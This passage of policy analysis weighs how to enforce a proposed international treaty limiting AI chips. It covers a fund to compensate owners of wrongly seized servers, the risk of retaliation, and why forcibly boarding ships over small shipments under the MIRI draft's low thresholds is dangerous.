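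Such a promise need not be expensive. Suppose officers wrongly hold 50 servers, worth $20 million in total, for a month. At 10% interest, the delay costs the owner about $170,000. If the 400 chips in the servers would have earned $3 an hour each, the owner also loses about $860,000 in rental income. A fund could cover 100 mistakes of this size each year for roughly $100 million. A small transit state might be more willing to hold a suspicious shipment while it checked the register if it knew the fund would pay.

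Money would not remove the risk of retaliation. Members would promise not to retaliate against measured protective actions, but a country outside the agreement could still seize cargo in return or stop exporting something the other side needed. Members might not feel safe either, because the Executive Council would review each action by consensus, which would let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

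The danger of a seizure depends partly on where it happens. Holding a crate in an airport warehouse is a local customs matter, and officials can return the goods if they are wrong. Boarding a ship against its government's wishes can lead to shooting. Both are milder than the attacks on data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten. A government that fails to stop chips in transit might therefore later have to choose between a much more dangerous operation and accepting the violation.

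The low limits in the MIRI draft make interdiction at sea more dangerous. Article XII allows members to interdict any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, so three eight-chip servers would qualify. Interdiction must be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out boarding a ship by force over three servers, but the state that sends the warship judges this first. Negotiators could reduce the risk by letting customs officers seize any unregistered chip on land and reserving forcible boarding for much larger shipments, such as the thousands of chips needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.
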